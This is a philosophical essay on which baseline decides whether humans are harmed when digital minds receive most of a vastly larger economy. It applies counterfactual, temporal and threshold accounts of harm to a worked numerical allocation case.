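# Baselines for harm when the human share of resources shrinks

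## The question and a worked case

In moral philosophy, to harm someone is, roughly, to make them worse off, and to benefit them is to make them better off. An employee whose employer promised her a 10 percent raise but gave her 2 percent is better off than she was last year but worse off than she had reason to expect. Whether the employer has harmed her depends on which comparison counts. The baseline is the situation with which a person's actual situation is compared.

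In ordinary cases the choice of baseline hardly matters. Someone whose bicycle is stolen is worse off than they were yesterday and worse off than if the theft had not happened. The choice matters when people gain something but get less than they expected, which could happen to humans if large numbers of digital minds come to exist. A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. It may have welfare, meaning that its life can go well or badly for it, or moral status, meaning that its interests count for its own sake. An economy with many such minds might be so large that humans own more than any earlier generation and still receive only a small part of what it produces. Whether this harms them or only fails to benefit them further depends on the baseline.

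Human holdings are the absolute amount of resources that humans have, and the human share is that amount as a fraction of all resources. Holdings can rise while the share falls, as when a farming family doubles its income in a country whose total income grows tenfold.

### Harm, benefit and the baseline

In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Immerman explains that on many accounts, an action or event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they are in a contrast case, called the baseline. The cause need not be an action, since a falling branch can injure someone's shoulder. The same event can also harm one person and help another. For example, a devastating point in a political debate helps the candidate who makes it and harms the opponent. A complete claim of harm therefore includes an event, a person and a baseline.

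Philosophers usually define benefit by reversing their definition of harm. Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, states what is probably the most widely held definition: an event harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off on balance had it not occurred, and benefits her if and only if she would have been worse off. Carlson attacks this definition, but the alternatives he considers still define harm and benefit as a pair. On other accounts, which involve no comparison, an event harms someone if it puts her in a state that is bad in itself or below some fixed threshold.

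Carlson's definition concerns overall harm, as distinct from pro tanto harm, which is harm in one respect. A rescuer who saves a man's life but breaks his leg probably benefits him overall but also does him a pro tanto harm. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh gives the example of a footballer who twists her ankle while scoring an important goal. The goal and the bonus pay may leave her better off, but the twisted ankle is still a pro tanto harm. Carlson and Immerman write about overall harm, while Unruh writes about pro tanto harm. Two people who seem to disagree about a case may simply be using the word differently. For example, a reform that raises a village's income but takes away its control of its land could be an overall benefit and a pro tanto harm, so someone who mentions only the benefit does not contradict someone who mentions only the harm. Below, "harm" without a qualifier means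 overall harm.

Whether a small allocation counts as harm matters because many moral views hold that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons to benefit them. On such a view, a person may decline to give a stranger $1,000 for almost any reason, but needs a very good reason to take $1,000 from the stranger. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* describes the notion of harm as essential to various deontological principles, which restrict what people may do even for the sake of good results. On these views, whoever decided on a small allocation owes humans a strong justification if it harms them, but a much weaker one may do if it only fails to benefit them.

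A related asymmetry, between doing harm and merely allowing it, is easy to confuse with this one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, anti-consequentialists almost universally regard doing harm as worse than allowing it, and consequentialists deny the difference. That dispute is about how an agent relates to a loss, so it presupposes that there is one. When humans' holdings grow but their share shrinks, the disputed question is whether they have suffered a loss at all.

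### Why the human share might be small

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, give a reason to expect conflict over resources even if everyone behaves well. They start from Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary being that gains so much from any sacrifice by others that utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total well-being, seems to require sacrificing everyone else to it. They replace this pejorative name with "super-beneficiary", meaning a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. They distinguish it from a being with superhuman moral status, a more controversial idea that their argument mostly doesn't rely on. Digital minds with the same moral status as humans would be enough for the argument, provided they derived much more well-being from each unit of resources.

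Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which this could happen. The least exotic is that digital minds might need less energy to live. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of digital life for every month of human life. Digital minds might also run thousands of times faster than brains, and so experience thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Their designers could give them more intense pleasures, too. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made human pains stronger than human pleasures because a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing in moments, while no single meal improves them nearly as much. Some of the nine routes depend on a particular theory of well-being. For example, a mind that wants only that at least fourteen stars exist is easy to satisfy, but its satisfaction counts for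 little on a view that identifies well-being with pleasure. Lower energy needs matter on almost any view that gives digital minds moral status.

Simple utilitarianism implies that if super-beneficiaries exist and humans are no longer useful to them, humans should hand over everything and perish. Most other moral theories reject this, often because they hold that nobody may seize what belongs to someone else. Shulman and Bostrom reply that such theories protect humans less than they seem to, because much of what people live on is not securely theirs in that sense. It comes from state aid, or from natural resources and other scarce goods to which many parties have claims. A super-beneficiary could have a stronger moral claim to those goods than a human. The amount that humans could defensibly claim would then shrink, even though nobody had violated anyone's rights.

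People often propose a universal basic income as a remedy for unemployment caused by AI. Suppose a fund pays 1,000 dollars a year to each of a billion humans, and 99 billion digital minds with an equally good claim then appear. Equal payments would fall to 10 dollars each, which might keep a digital mind running but would not feed a person. The fund could aim for equal benefits instead, but then most of the money would go to the minds that are cheapest to keep alive. Shulman and Bostrom see two ways out, both of which most people would find uncomfortable. One is to favour humans over beings with equal status and greater need, and the other is to limit how fast digital minds may reproduce. Voting raises the same difficulty, because if each digital mind has one vote, a large digital majority could control both the transfer payments and the system of property rights.

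The argument doesn't specify a baseline for harm. Human claims shrink compared with a world that has the same resources and no digital claimants. But digital minds might produce most of those resources, so a world without digital minds might be much poorer. Someone who thinks the arrival of super-beneficiaries would be bad for humans has to say which of these worlds is the right comparison.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* raises a different objection. Shulman and Bostrom define super-beneficiaries as individuals, but the first route they list is rapid reproduction, which makes digital minds numerous without making any one of them unusual. This is a fair point about definitions, but it weakens the conclusion about resources less, because a billion modest claims can crowd out human claims as much as one huge claim can.

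Shulman and Bostrom then compare three policies:

- Policy A gives 100 percent of resources to humans.
- Policy B gives 100 percent to super-beneficiaries.
- Policy C gives 99.99 percent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 percent to humans.

For someone who cares only about total well-being, C is about 99.99 percent as good as B. Shulman and Bostrom think C could be nearly as good for humans as A, because such a world would be so rich. They therefore recommend making C more likely at the expense of both A and B, partly to hedge against moral error and partly for practical political reasons. They think the harder problem is keeping such a bargain stable once digital minds outnumber and outpace humans.

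In a later paper, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman suggest both a lower and a higher floor. They say that one could make a plausible case for giving every person at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, and a weaker case for leaving existing humanity in control of a significant fraction, such as 10 percent. With about eight billion people, a quadrillionth each is 0.0008 percent in total, less than a tenth of what policy C allows. The two floors differ by a factor of more than ten thousand. People who had heard only of the lower floor would have very different expectations from people who had heard only of the higher one, and would feel very differently about a share of 1 percent.

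### What experts expect

All this is speculative. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 people, most of them specialists in digital minds, AI, philosophy or forecasting, conducted in February and March 2025. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, and asked participants to consider only systems whose capacity for welfare was at least roughly that of a typical human. The median participant put the chance that digital minds are possible in principle at 90 percent, and the chance that one will ever be created at 73 percent. The median probabilities that one will be created were 20 percent by 2030, 50 percent by 2050 and 65 percent by 2100.

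Participants were more doubtful about super-beneficiaries. Caviola and Saad asked them to suppose that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to estimate what share of all digital welfare ten years later would belong to minds with more than 1,000 times a human's welfare capacity. The most common answer was zero. The median was 7.5 percent and the mean 23.1 percent, so a minority must have given much higher figures. Some doubters thought the engineering would be too hard to finish in ten years, or saw no commercial reason to build a few giant minds when many small ones would be cheaper and easier to manage. Others questioned whether it makes sense to say that one being has 1,000 times the welfare capacity of another. In support of a larger share, participants cited faster hardware and the lack of any known upper limit, and noted that even a handful of such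 minds could account for most of the total.

These answers count against Shulman and Bostrom's scenario less than they might appear to, because Shulman and Bostrom ask how much well-being a mind gets per unit of resources, while the survey asked how much one mind can have in total. A digital mind with an ordinary human capacity for welfare that needed a hundredth of the resources a human does would be a super-beneficiary by their definition but would fall far short of the survey's threshold. The survey's estimates of collective welfare capacity are more relevant to minds that are numerous and need few resources. On the same assumption about the first digital mind, the median estimates were that digital minds' collective capacity would match that of a billion humans within five years.

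Neither result is a forecast of the human share. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through digital-minds research groups and warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find the subject plausible or important. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adds that estimates of collective welfare require some idea of what AI cognition would be like and how large a single individual is, and neither question is settled. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues from the architecture of current artificial neural networks that these networks are unlikely to be conscious, though it does not rule out artificial consciousness in general. If this also holds for the systems that companies go on to build, there may be no digital claimants with welfare at stake, but the puzzle about baselines would remain for any other party that came to receive most of a growing economy.

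### The standard case

A single set of numbers makes the competing baselines easier to compare. This example, called the standard case, uses assumed figures chosen for simplicity.

Humans start with the whole economy of 100 units, and their population stays constant. Thirty years later, digital minds exist and output has reached 10,000 units. An allocator, meaning the person, institution or AI system that decides who receives which resources, gives humans 500 units, or 5 percent. A published plan had promised them 2,000 units, or 20 percent. Without digital minds, humans would hold 150 units. The allocator says that its only other option was to give them 50. An adequate life for all humans requires 80.

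Human holdings have grown fivefold, while the human share has fallen to a twentieth of what it was. Output has grown by 16 to 17 percent a year, and human holdings by about 5.5 percent. Without digital minds, human holdings would have grown by about 1.4 percent a year.

| Point of comparison | Units at that point | Difference from the actual 500 |
|---|---:|---:|
| What humans held thirty years earlier | 100 | +400 |
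| A world without digital minds | 150 | +350 |
| The published plan | 2,000 | −1,500 |
| The allocator's stated alternative | 50 | +450 |
| The cost of an adequate life for all humans | 80 | +420 |

In every row, humans hold 500 units and the other 9,500 go elsewhere. Two people could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether humans have been harmed, because one compares the 500 with what humans held in the past and the other compares it with the plan.

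Counting the positive and negative rows does not settle the question. Four of the five differences are positive, but a second broken promise would add another negative row without taking any units from anyone. The fact that the shortfall against the plan is the largest number in the column does not settle it either.

The table also measures resources, whereas harm concerns how well people's lives go. Reading a plus sign as "better off" assumes that more resources always make humans better off and that nothing else about their situation matters to them. This assumption is a convenient starting point, but people who expected 2,000 units and received 500 might well dispute it.

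Some of the figures are also easier to check than others. Accountants could verify the 100 and the 500, and anyone can read the plan. The 150 is an estimate of a situation that never occurred. The only evidence for the 50 is the allocator's word, and a lower number makes the allocator look more generous.

The rows also suit different complaints. Someone who asks whether the arrival of digital minds harmed humans will look first at the 150. If the complaint is that the allocator's decision harmed humans, they will look at the 50 if the allocator described its options truthfully, or at the 2,000 if the plan entitled humans to what it promised.

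## Harm as being worse off than one would have been

On the counterfactual account, a widely held definition of harm that Carlson attacks, an event harms someone if and only if they would have been better off without it. The baseline therefore changes with the event being assessed. In the standard case, humans end up with 500 units, but some events in the case harm them and others benefit them.

### The closest-world test

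Nobody can observe what would have happened, so defenders of the account usually rely on a test from the logic of conditionals. A possible world is a complete way things could have gone, and the closest possible world is the one most similar to the actual world. As Hanna (2015) states the account in *Harm*, an event is overall harmful for a person if and only if the person is better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur than they are as a result of the event.

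Suppose a driver runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's arm. To apply the test, we imagine a history in which the driver doesn't run the light, changing as little else as possible. In that history the driver brakes. Supposing that nobody ever invented cars would also remove the event, but it would change far more. We then follow the consequences of the driver braking, and the cyclist rides home unhurt. Her life goes better in this history than in the real one, so running the light harmed her, and the difference is the size of the harm.

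The test is normally applied with the past held fixed. Supposing that the driver braked doesn't include supposing that she had grown up with stricter parents, since that would change decades of history to explain one second of driving. Philosophers call such reasoning backtracking, and Carlson notes that on a widely held view it is acceptable only in quite special contexts.

Carlson argues that to judge whether a future event would harm someone, we should compare two merely possible histories, one with the event and one without it. For example, escaping from a North Korean labour camp would benefit you because you would be better off than if you stayed in the camp. How well off you are now, outside any camp, is irrelevant. Likewise, someone who asks today whether a future 5 percent rule would harm humans should compare the future with the rule to the same future without it, not to the 100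 units humans hold today.

### What speaks for the account

The account explains how an event can harm someone without making anything in their present life worse. Hanna imagines a patient who will die without a medication that someone is bringing her. A thief steals it on the way, and she dies. The thief never touched the patient and took nothing she already had, but she would have lived if the theft hadn't happened, so it harmed her. The account also explains how death can be bad for the person who dies. Carlson points out that a fatal accident harms someone who would otherwise have had a mostly good future.

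Harm also comes in degrees. If humans would otherwise have had 2,000 units of resources, a cut to 1,500 leaves them with 500 fewer, and a cut to 500 leaves them with 1,500 fewer. Assuming well-being rises in proportion to resources, the deeper cut is three times as harmful.

An event can also harm someone when nobody is to blame. Hanna agrees with the philosopher Ben Bradley that a boulder harms the person it hits in the same way whether it fell by itself or somebody pushed it. An economist could therefore estimate how much an allocation harmed humans before anyone had settled whether the allocator acted wrongly.

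### One outcome, several events

In the standard case, asking whether humans' small share harmed them isn't enough, because several events led to that share and each has its own closest world in which it didn't happen.

| Event | What would have happened without it | Human holdings in that case | Effect on humans |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Creating digital minds | A smaller economy with only humans in it | 150 | Benefit of 350 |
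| Adopting the 5 percent rule | The allocator chooses its stated alternative | 50 | Benefit of 450 |
| Adopting the 5 percent rule | The published plan stays in force | 2,000 | Harm of 1,500 |
| Abandoning the 20 percent plan | The allocator carries out the plan | 2,000 | Harm of 1,500 |

The 5 percent rule appears twice because the standard case doesn't settle what the allocator would have done without it. The other rows can all be true at once. Suppose the allocator abandons the plan in year 20 and commits the money elsewhere, so that by year 30 its only options are to give humans 500 units or 50. Abandoning the plan then harmed humans, and adopting the 5 percent rule ten years later benefited them. An allocator that wants to look generous will therefore emphasize the year 30 decision rather than the year 20 decision its critics will raise.

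Subtracting the benefit of 350 from the harm of 1,500 would be a mistake, because no event in the story left humans 1,150 units worse off. The benefit is measured against a world without digital minds, and the harm against a world with digital minds and a kept promise.

The last row also holds only if nothing else would have stopped the plan. If a court would have struck the plan down anyway, humans would have received no more had it not been abandoned, so the account implies that abandoning it did them no overall harm. Many philosophers regard this as the account's most serious problem.

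### Batman's golf clubs

Bradley raised a different objection in 2012. In his example, Batman buys golf clubs, intending to give them to Robin, who would have been happy to have them. The Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had given him the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. Bradley finds this implausible, because Batman merely failed to benefit Robin. If he is right, an allocator that drops a plan to give humans a generous share of resources may also have merely failed to benefit them.

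This account does not count every missed benefit as a harm, so the objection is less serious than it would otherwise be. *Doing Harm* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg 2023) discusses a case in which Clark has a $50 bill in his pocket, wonders for no particular reason whether to give it to Jimmy, and decides not to. Jimmy would have been better off with the money. But if Clark had not made that decision, he might well have dithered or forgotten about it, and Jimmy would still have gone without. No event in the case left Jimmy worse off than he would have been without it, so the account does not count him as harmed.

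This defence works only if absences are not events. If "Jimmy's not receiving $50" were an event, it would harm him. By the same reasoning, "Jimmy's not receiving $1,000" would harm him even if Clark had handed over the $50, and almost everyone would be suffering countless harms at every moment. Defenders of the account therefore have good reason not to count absences as events. Bradley's objection then applies only to benefits that were already on their way, as Robin's clubs were.

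Some critics respond by choosing a different baseline. Immerman's baseline is how the person would have fared if the agent had done nothing to them, and some formal definitions of harm use a default level of well-being. Others keep the counterfactual comparison and try to explain Batman's case.

#### How near was the better world?

In *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, Klocksiem (2012) argues that these comparisons depend on context, as "would have" statements generally do. In one of Klocksiem's cases, Archie buys a hat for Jughead and then decides to keep it. Someone who changes his mind so easily was perhaps never likely to hand over the hat, so he may keep it even in the closest world where he doesn't make that decision. Klocksiem suggests that we tend to speak of harm when the better world was so near that something had to intervene to prevent it, and of a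 failure to benefit when it was remote and something would have had to intervene to bring it about.

This fits many cases, but Hanna shows that it doesn't remove the problem. If Archie kept the hat out of selfishness, his generous intention may have been shaky. But suppose he firmly intended to give Jughead the hat, and would have done so if a fashion critic hadn't mocked it and made him worry that Jughead wouldn't like it. The account then implies that his change of mind harmed Jughead. Batman's case could easily be like this, since the Joker had to dissuade him.

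Klocksiem's suggestion is useful for assessing allocators because it makes evidence about a plan's funding and preparation directly relevant to whether dropping the plan harmed humans. A 20 percent plan that has passed into law, with a budget and staff, is much nearer to being carried out than a 20 percent figure in a speech.

#### Accepting that Batman harmed Robin

Hanna's own reply is that changing one's mind can harm people. Hanna argues that the Joker harmed Robin by preventing him from getting the clubs. But the Joker did this only by getting Batman to change his mind, and that change of mind had the same effect on Robin. So if the Joker harmed Robin, Batman's change of mind must have harmed him too.

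Someone could reply that golf clubs are too trivial for anyone, even the Joker, to have harmed Robin. Hanna thinks the harm is real but small, and adds that a defender of the account could require harms to exceed some minimum size. Neither reply helps much with the standard case, where the shortfall is three times everything humans hold. Suppose a lobbyist persuades the allocator to drop the plan. It is hard to deny that the lobbyist harmed humans by leaving them 1,500 units worse off, and the lobbyist did so only through the allocator's decision. I find no difference between the lobbyist and the allocator that matters to how humans fare.

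Hanna accepts that this makes some harms less important than people usually assume. If Batman had intended to give Robin a fortune but changed his mind, he would do Robin a large harm, but he might still be free to keep his money. A harm's moral weight depends not only on its size but also on matters such as rights and desert. Feit (2019), in *Harming by Failing to Benefit*, likewise holds that the disputed cases are harms, which Feit calls preventive harms, and that we can explain away the intuition that they aren't. Feit argues that this is consistent with various plausible views about harm's moral significance. Folland (2023), in *Feit on the Normative Importance of Harm*, argues that this defence fails because the account still doesn't fit standard views about why harm matters.

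This reply has a drawback. If Hanna and Feit are right, an allocator that drops the plan harms humans, but that alone doesn't show that dropping the plan requires a stronger justification than merely failing to benefit them would. We would also have to know what humans were entitled to.

#### Harm that nobody does

Klocksiem (2022), in *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account*, offers another response, which separates the existence of harm from responsibility for it. Robin suffers a harm, but Batman doesn't do it to him. As Carlson and colleagues set out the proposal, an agent does harm only if causally or morally responsible for a "final" harm, meaning one that is not harmful merely because of something else it produces. Stubbing a toe is harmful because it produces pain, so the pain is the final harm. Batman's decision is at most harmful in the way that stubbing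 a toe is. He plays only a passive part in whatever final harm Robin suffers, and he broke no obligation to prevent it.

Carlson and colleagues object that Klocksiem still has to say that Batman's *decision* harms Robin, which critics of the account typically find implausible. They also find it odd to say that someone did a thing that is a harm to Robin without doing Robin harm, since a person who performs a kick also kicks.

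Klocksiem also has to identify a final harm, which is difficult because Batman's decision causes Robin no pain. The only good candidate seems to be an absence, such as Robin's not being as happy as he would have been otherwise. But if absences count as events, every missed benefit is again a harm.

Their remaining objection, the most relevant here, is a case in which Batman has bought two sets of clubs, one superb and one slightly worse but still very good. He gives Robin the slightly worse set, but would otherwise have given him the superb one. Klocksiem's proposal seems to imply that Batman does harm to Robin by giving him these clubs, because he actively makes Robin their owner, but would have done no harm by keeping both sets. The standard case is closer to this one than to Bradley's, since the allocator gives humans much more than they had but less than planned. Under the proposal, an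 allocator that gave humans a quarter of the promised amount could count as doing harm, while one that passively kept everything would not.

Purves (2019), in *Harming as Making Worse Off*, draws a similar line, counting an event as harm only if it makes a person occupy their level of well-being rather than merely allowing them to. This condition may rule out harm in Bradley's case, because Batman leaves Robin as he was. It is less likely to rule out harm by an allocator whose own payments set human holdings at 500.

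### A withdrawn plan and a plan nobody considered

Two hypothetical allocators each give humans 500 units out of 10,000. The first had a settled plan to give them 2,000, with the money set aside, but withdrew the plan after a dispute. The second adopted a 5 percent rule at the start and never considered anything higher.

The closest world in which the withdrawal doesn't happen is one in which humans receive 2,000 units, so the withdrawal harmed them by 1,500 units. The other allocator never decided against giving more. Had it not adopted its 5 percent rule, it might have chosen 4 percent or 6 percent, or deliberated for another month. Nothing in its history makes 20 percent the likely alternative. If it had briefly considered 20 percent and dismissed the idea, it would be in Clark's position with the $50 bill, and the verdict would probably stay the same.

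So an allocator can harm one population and not another, even if both end up with the same holdings in economies of the same size. This looks strange if harm depends on how people end up, but less strange if it depends on what an event did to them, since only one of these histories contains an event that took away 1,500 units humans would otherwise have had.

An awkward result of this comparison is that an allocator could avoid this kind of harm by never forming a generous intention. On this account, an allocator that planned to be generous and then backed out does more harm than one that never considered humans at all. A defender can reply, with Hanna, that the account concerns harm, not blame, and that never considering humans may be the worse fault.

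On this account, harm also depends on how firm the plan was, not on whether anyone knew about it. Withdrawing a secret plan that the allocator would have carried out deprives humans of as many units as withdrawing a published one. If the allocator published the 20 percent plan for show and always meant to give 5 percent, cancelling it doesn't change what humans receive, so the cancellation does no harm through lost resources. People who relied on the fake plan were still misled, and they have a complaint about deception or broken expectations.

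### When the harmful option is the better one

Carlson raises a deeper objection, which would remain even if everyone agreed about Batman. Any account of harm should imply that people have some reason to avoid being harmed. More precisely, you have at least some self-interested reason to choose an available action that would benefit you over one that would not, and to choose one that would not harm you over one that would. Carlson argues that the counterfactual account violates this principle.

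In Carlson's example, you can throw a dart at either of two boards. Hitting board 1 wins $1,000, and hitting the thin ring around it wins $1,200, but you aren't skilled enough to hit the ring on purpose. Hitting board 2 wins $100. If you hit board 1, you would otherwise have hit the ring by accident. If you hit board 2, you would otherwise have missed everything. The account therefore implies that hitting board 1 would harm you and hitting board 2 would benefit you, even though you have no reason to prefer $100 to $1,000.

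The same structure can arise for an allocator. Suppose it could give humans 2,000 or 500 units under one draft budget, or 50 or 10 units under another. If it gave 500, it would otherwise have given 2,000, so giving 500 would harm humans. If it gave 50, it would otherwise have given 10, so giving 50 would benefit them. An allocator that tried to benefit humans and avoid harming them would therefore give them 50 units rather than 500.

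Hanna's distinction between size and moral weight doesn't answer this, because Carlson's principle requires only some reason, however weak, to favour a benefit over a harm, and here there is none.

*How Harms Can Be Better than Benefits* (Feit 2022) accepts that a harmful act can leave someone much better off than a beneficial one. *Benefits Are Better than Harms* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg 2024) reports that Feit suspects some of the examples rely on illegitimate backtracking and explains the rest by "plural harm", the idea that several events can together harm or benefit people even when no single event does. Giving 500 units might by itself harm humans but belong to a group of events that together benefit them.

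Carlson and colleagues reply that the required group often doesn't exist. In one of their cases, you press the second-best of four buttons because you like using your left hand, and the two good buttons are on the left. That preference alone explains why you did well, and Feit's definition excludes groups in which a smaller part already accounts for the benefit. In the allocator's case, the choice of the generous budget would likewise explain the benefit alone. They also doubt that learning about such groups would make the original verdict easier to accept, and I agree. Someone choosing between 500 and 50 for humans needs to know which is better for humans, and that is obvious without any theory of groups.

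One could also revise the account so that an act harms someone whenever another available act would have been better for them. Giving 500 and giving 50 would then both count as harms, and Carlson's reversal would disappear. But giving a stranger $1,000 would also harm her if you could have given her $2,000, and giving humans even a 20 percent share would harm them if 21 percent was possible.

Another view is that an act harms someone only relative to a stated alternative. Giving humans 500 harms them relative to giving them 2,000 and benefits them relative to giving them 50. This describes the facts accurately, but Carlson, following Bradley, objects that almost every act then harms people relative to one alternative and benefits them relative to another, so nobody could obey a rule against harming. The view also doesn't help with the dispute between humans and the allocator, who already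 agree on both comparisons and disagree about which one matters.

### Limiting the alternatives

Thieme, in *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, offers a more principled way to choose the comparison. Thieme traces the problem to the assumption that every act should be compared with whatever would have replaced it. In one case, Arya has a painful disease and can take one of three drugs. The red drug would cure her. One blue drug would ease her symptoms but leave her with a life not worth living, and the other blue drug would do nothing. She takes the partly effective blue drug because she likes blue, and would otherwise have taken the useless one. The counterfactual account implies that her choice benefited her, though she passed up a cure.

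Thieme's remedy is to divide all the outcomes the agent could have brought about into those worth wanting for the person affected and the rest. An outcome is worth wanting if the person's life in it is more similar to their life in the best available outcome than to their life in the worst. Similarity depends mainly on lifetime well-being, but also on such things as whether life is improving or declining. An act benefits the person if its outcome is in the better group and harms them if it is in the worse one. Both blue drugs lead to outcomes in the worse group, so taking either harms Arya.

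This answers Carlson's objection. Because a single line divides the options, a better option can never count as harmful while a worse one counts as beneficial. If ending up with 500 units harms humans, ending up with 50 must harm them too.

The account helps much less with Bradley's case. If Batman could only give Robin the clubs or keep them, keeping them leads to the worst available outcome and so harms Robin, as it does on the original account. If Batman could also have burned down Robin's house, Robin's life without the clubs is much more like his life with them than like his life after the fire, so keeping the clubs counts as benefiting Robin. Neither result matches Bradley's judgment that Batman merely failed to benefit him. People nearly always have some terrible option available, so the account risks counting many ordinary acts of stinginess as benefits.

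In the standard case, suppose the allocator could have given humans 2,000, 500 or 50 units, and the 5 percent rule gives them 500. Humans started with 100 and need 80 for an adequate life, so 500 or 2,000 would improve their lives, while 50 would leave them below an adequate level. Thieme admits that the notion of similarity is vague, but 500 plausibly belongs with 2,000 here, even though it is much nearer to 50 in raw units, and so the rule benefits humans. If the allocator could never have given them only 50, then 500 is the worst humans could have received, and the rule harms them.

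## Harm as becoming worse off and harm as being badly off

The counterfactual account depends on a claim about what would have happened, which the allocator and its critics dispute in the standard case. Two rival accounts don't need this claim. On the temporal account, an event harms someone if and only if it leaves them worse off than they were before. On the non-comparative account, an event harms someone if and only if it puts them in a bad state or below a fixed threshold. If we look only at holdings, both accounts imply that a rise from 100 units to 500 did humans no harm, whatever the published plan had promised.

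### Worse off than before

In *What it means to suffer harm*, Zhou (2021) defends the temporal account, on which to be harmed is to become worse off than before, while calling it the most unpopular account of harm. Its appeal is clearest with ordinary injuries. A broken leg is a harm because the leg used to work, and we can know this without knowing how the day would otherwise have gone. The account also separates harming people from failing to benefit them, since someone who misses out on a gift is no worse off than before.

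Defenders of the view that harm is becoming worse off disagree about whether every worsening is a harm. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, holds that someone suffers harm only if some causal process lowers one of their interests from an earlier level, but that not every such drop is a harm. Perry suggests that only setbacks to core interests count, such as health, autonomy and freedom from pain. Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, holds that an event harms a person if and only if it causes them to be worse off than before, at least in some respect. The philosopher Bennett Foddy defends a hedonist version, which measures well-being by how pleasant life is. If human incomes rose fivefold but human life became less pleasant, Foddy's version would imply a harm that the figures for holdings don't show.

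In the standard case, falling 1,500 units short of the plan doesn't count as a loss, because humans never held the planned 2,000. Perry discusses a similar example from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, in which a doctor's treatment improves a patient's condition, but less than it should have because the doctor was negligent. Feinberg thinks the doctor harmed the patient. Perry thinks the doctor only failed to confer a benefit, even though she had a duty to do better. By Perry's reasoning, an allocator that promised 20 percent and delivered 5 percent could have broken a duty without harming anyone.

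Perry makes a similar point about promises. Suppose someone promises you that she will turn a pirouette at noon tomorrow, and doesn't. You never find out, and you made no plans that depended on it. She has violated your right to have the promise kept, but it would be very implausible to say that she has harmed you. A broken promise can harm someone who relied on it, however. For example, a family that borrowed heavily against its part of the promised 2,000 units could end up poorer than before the plan existed.

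### Benefits that never arrive

The usual objection to the temporal account is that people can be harmed without becoming worse off. In an example from *Harm and Causation* (Northcott 2015), someone stops a surgeon from performing an operation that would cure your blindness. You are no worse off than before, since you were already blind, but it seems obvious that this person harmed you.

In a similar case, a doctor delays a patient's recovery. Unruh replies by comparing the patient's condition with an earlier date. The patient is worse off than before falling ill, and the delay makes that harm last longer. This works for illnesses, but someone blind from birth has no earlier, sighted state to compare with. It also doesn't show that humans are harmed in the standard case, because they held less at every earlier date.

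Another reply, from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, is that a person's present prospects are part of how well off they are now. Humans had a good prospect of 2,000 units the day before the allocator dropped the plan and a prospect of only 500 the day after. If prospects count, the allocator made humans worse off than before, and the temporal account implies a harm after all.

There are good reasons to resist this reply. Rabenberg (2015) argues in *Harm* that people want a chance of a benefit only for the sake of the benefit, so losing the chance doesn't in itself lower their well-being. The reply would also turn every prevented benefit into a harm. In *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, Shiffrin (2012) considers someone whom a rescuer is about to save when a third party intervenes. If we call this person worse off than before because the rescue was about to succeed, we are comparing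 their situation with the one they would have been in if they had been rescued, and the temporal account becomes the counterfactual one.

Perry tentatively proposes a narrower exception for natural potentials. A body tends to heal itself, so interfering with its recovery takes something away from the patient. Perry admits that one could describe almost any missed benefit as an unrealized potential, and therefore requires that the potential be part of the affected being's nature. Humans have no natural tendency to receive a fifth of an economy's output, so the exception doesn't cover the plan.

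Rabenberg gives a different criterion, using two cases about Bob. In one, Bob has a cold that will clear up today unless the room gets warmer. Someone turns up the heating, the germs survive and Bob stays ill until tomorrow. In the other, Bob is healthy and has taken a pill that will soon give him astounding health, but only if the room stays cool. Someone turns up the heating and the pill does nothing. Rabenberg judges that Bob suffers a harm to his health only in the first case, although Bob misses a larger benefit in the second. To explain this, Rabenberg proposes that preventing a benefit harms someone only if it leaves them poorly off in the relevant respect.

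Rabenberg therefore adds harmful preventions of this kind to the temporal account. If humans had 50 units and needed 80, blocking a rise to 100 would harm them. Blocking a rise from 500 to 2,000 would not, if people with an adequate life aren't poorly off. The amended account handles the cases of the blind patient and the cold, and it still implies no harm in the standard case.

### Decline and the choice of starting date

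The opposite worry concerns people who are already in decline. In one of Unruh's cases, a doctor gives a terminally ill patient a drug that slightly slows her deterioration. She is still worse off after taking it than before, so the temporal account seems to imply that the doctor harmed her.

Unruh answers by separating suffering harm from being harmed by someone. The patient suffers harm because her health is getting worse, but the drug didn't cause the decline. Suppose human labour were losing its value, so that human holdings were on course to fall from 100 units to 40, and an allocator's payments kept them at 70. Humans would suffer a loss of 30, but the allocator wouldn't have inflicted it. The loss would be a harm even if everyone saw it coming. As Rabenberg points out, a dying patient can reasonably expect to get steadily worse, and each stage is still a harm.

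Choosing a starting date is harder. Suppose human holdings rise from 100 units in year 0 to 800 in year 20 and then fall to 500 in year 30. Humans are then 400 units better off than in year 0 but 300 units worse off than in year 20, and "before" in the definition could refer to either year.

In *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh (2024) discusses a case with the same structure, adapted from an objection by Carlson, Johansson and Risberg. Cesar's well-being is at 0 and will stay there unless he takes a pill. The pill raises it to 10 for a time, and then it settles at 1. The temporal account implies that Cesar suffers harm when he drops from 10 to 1, although without the pill he would never have risen above 0. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg's objection is easy to share, because taking the pill doesn't seem bad in any way.

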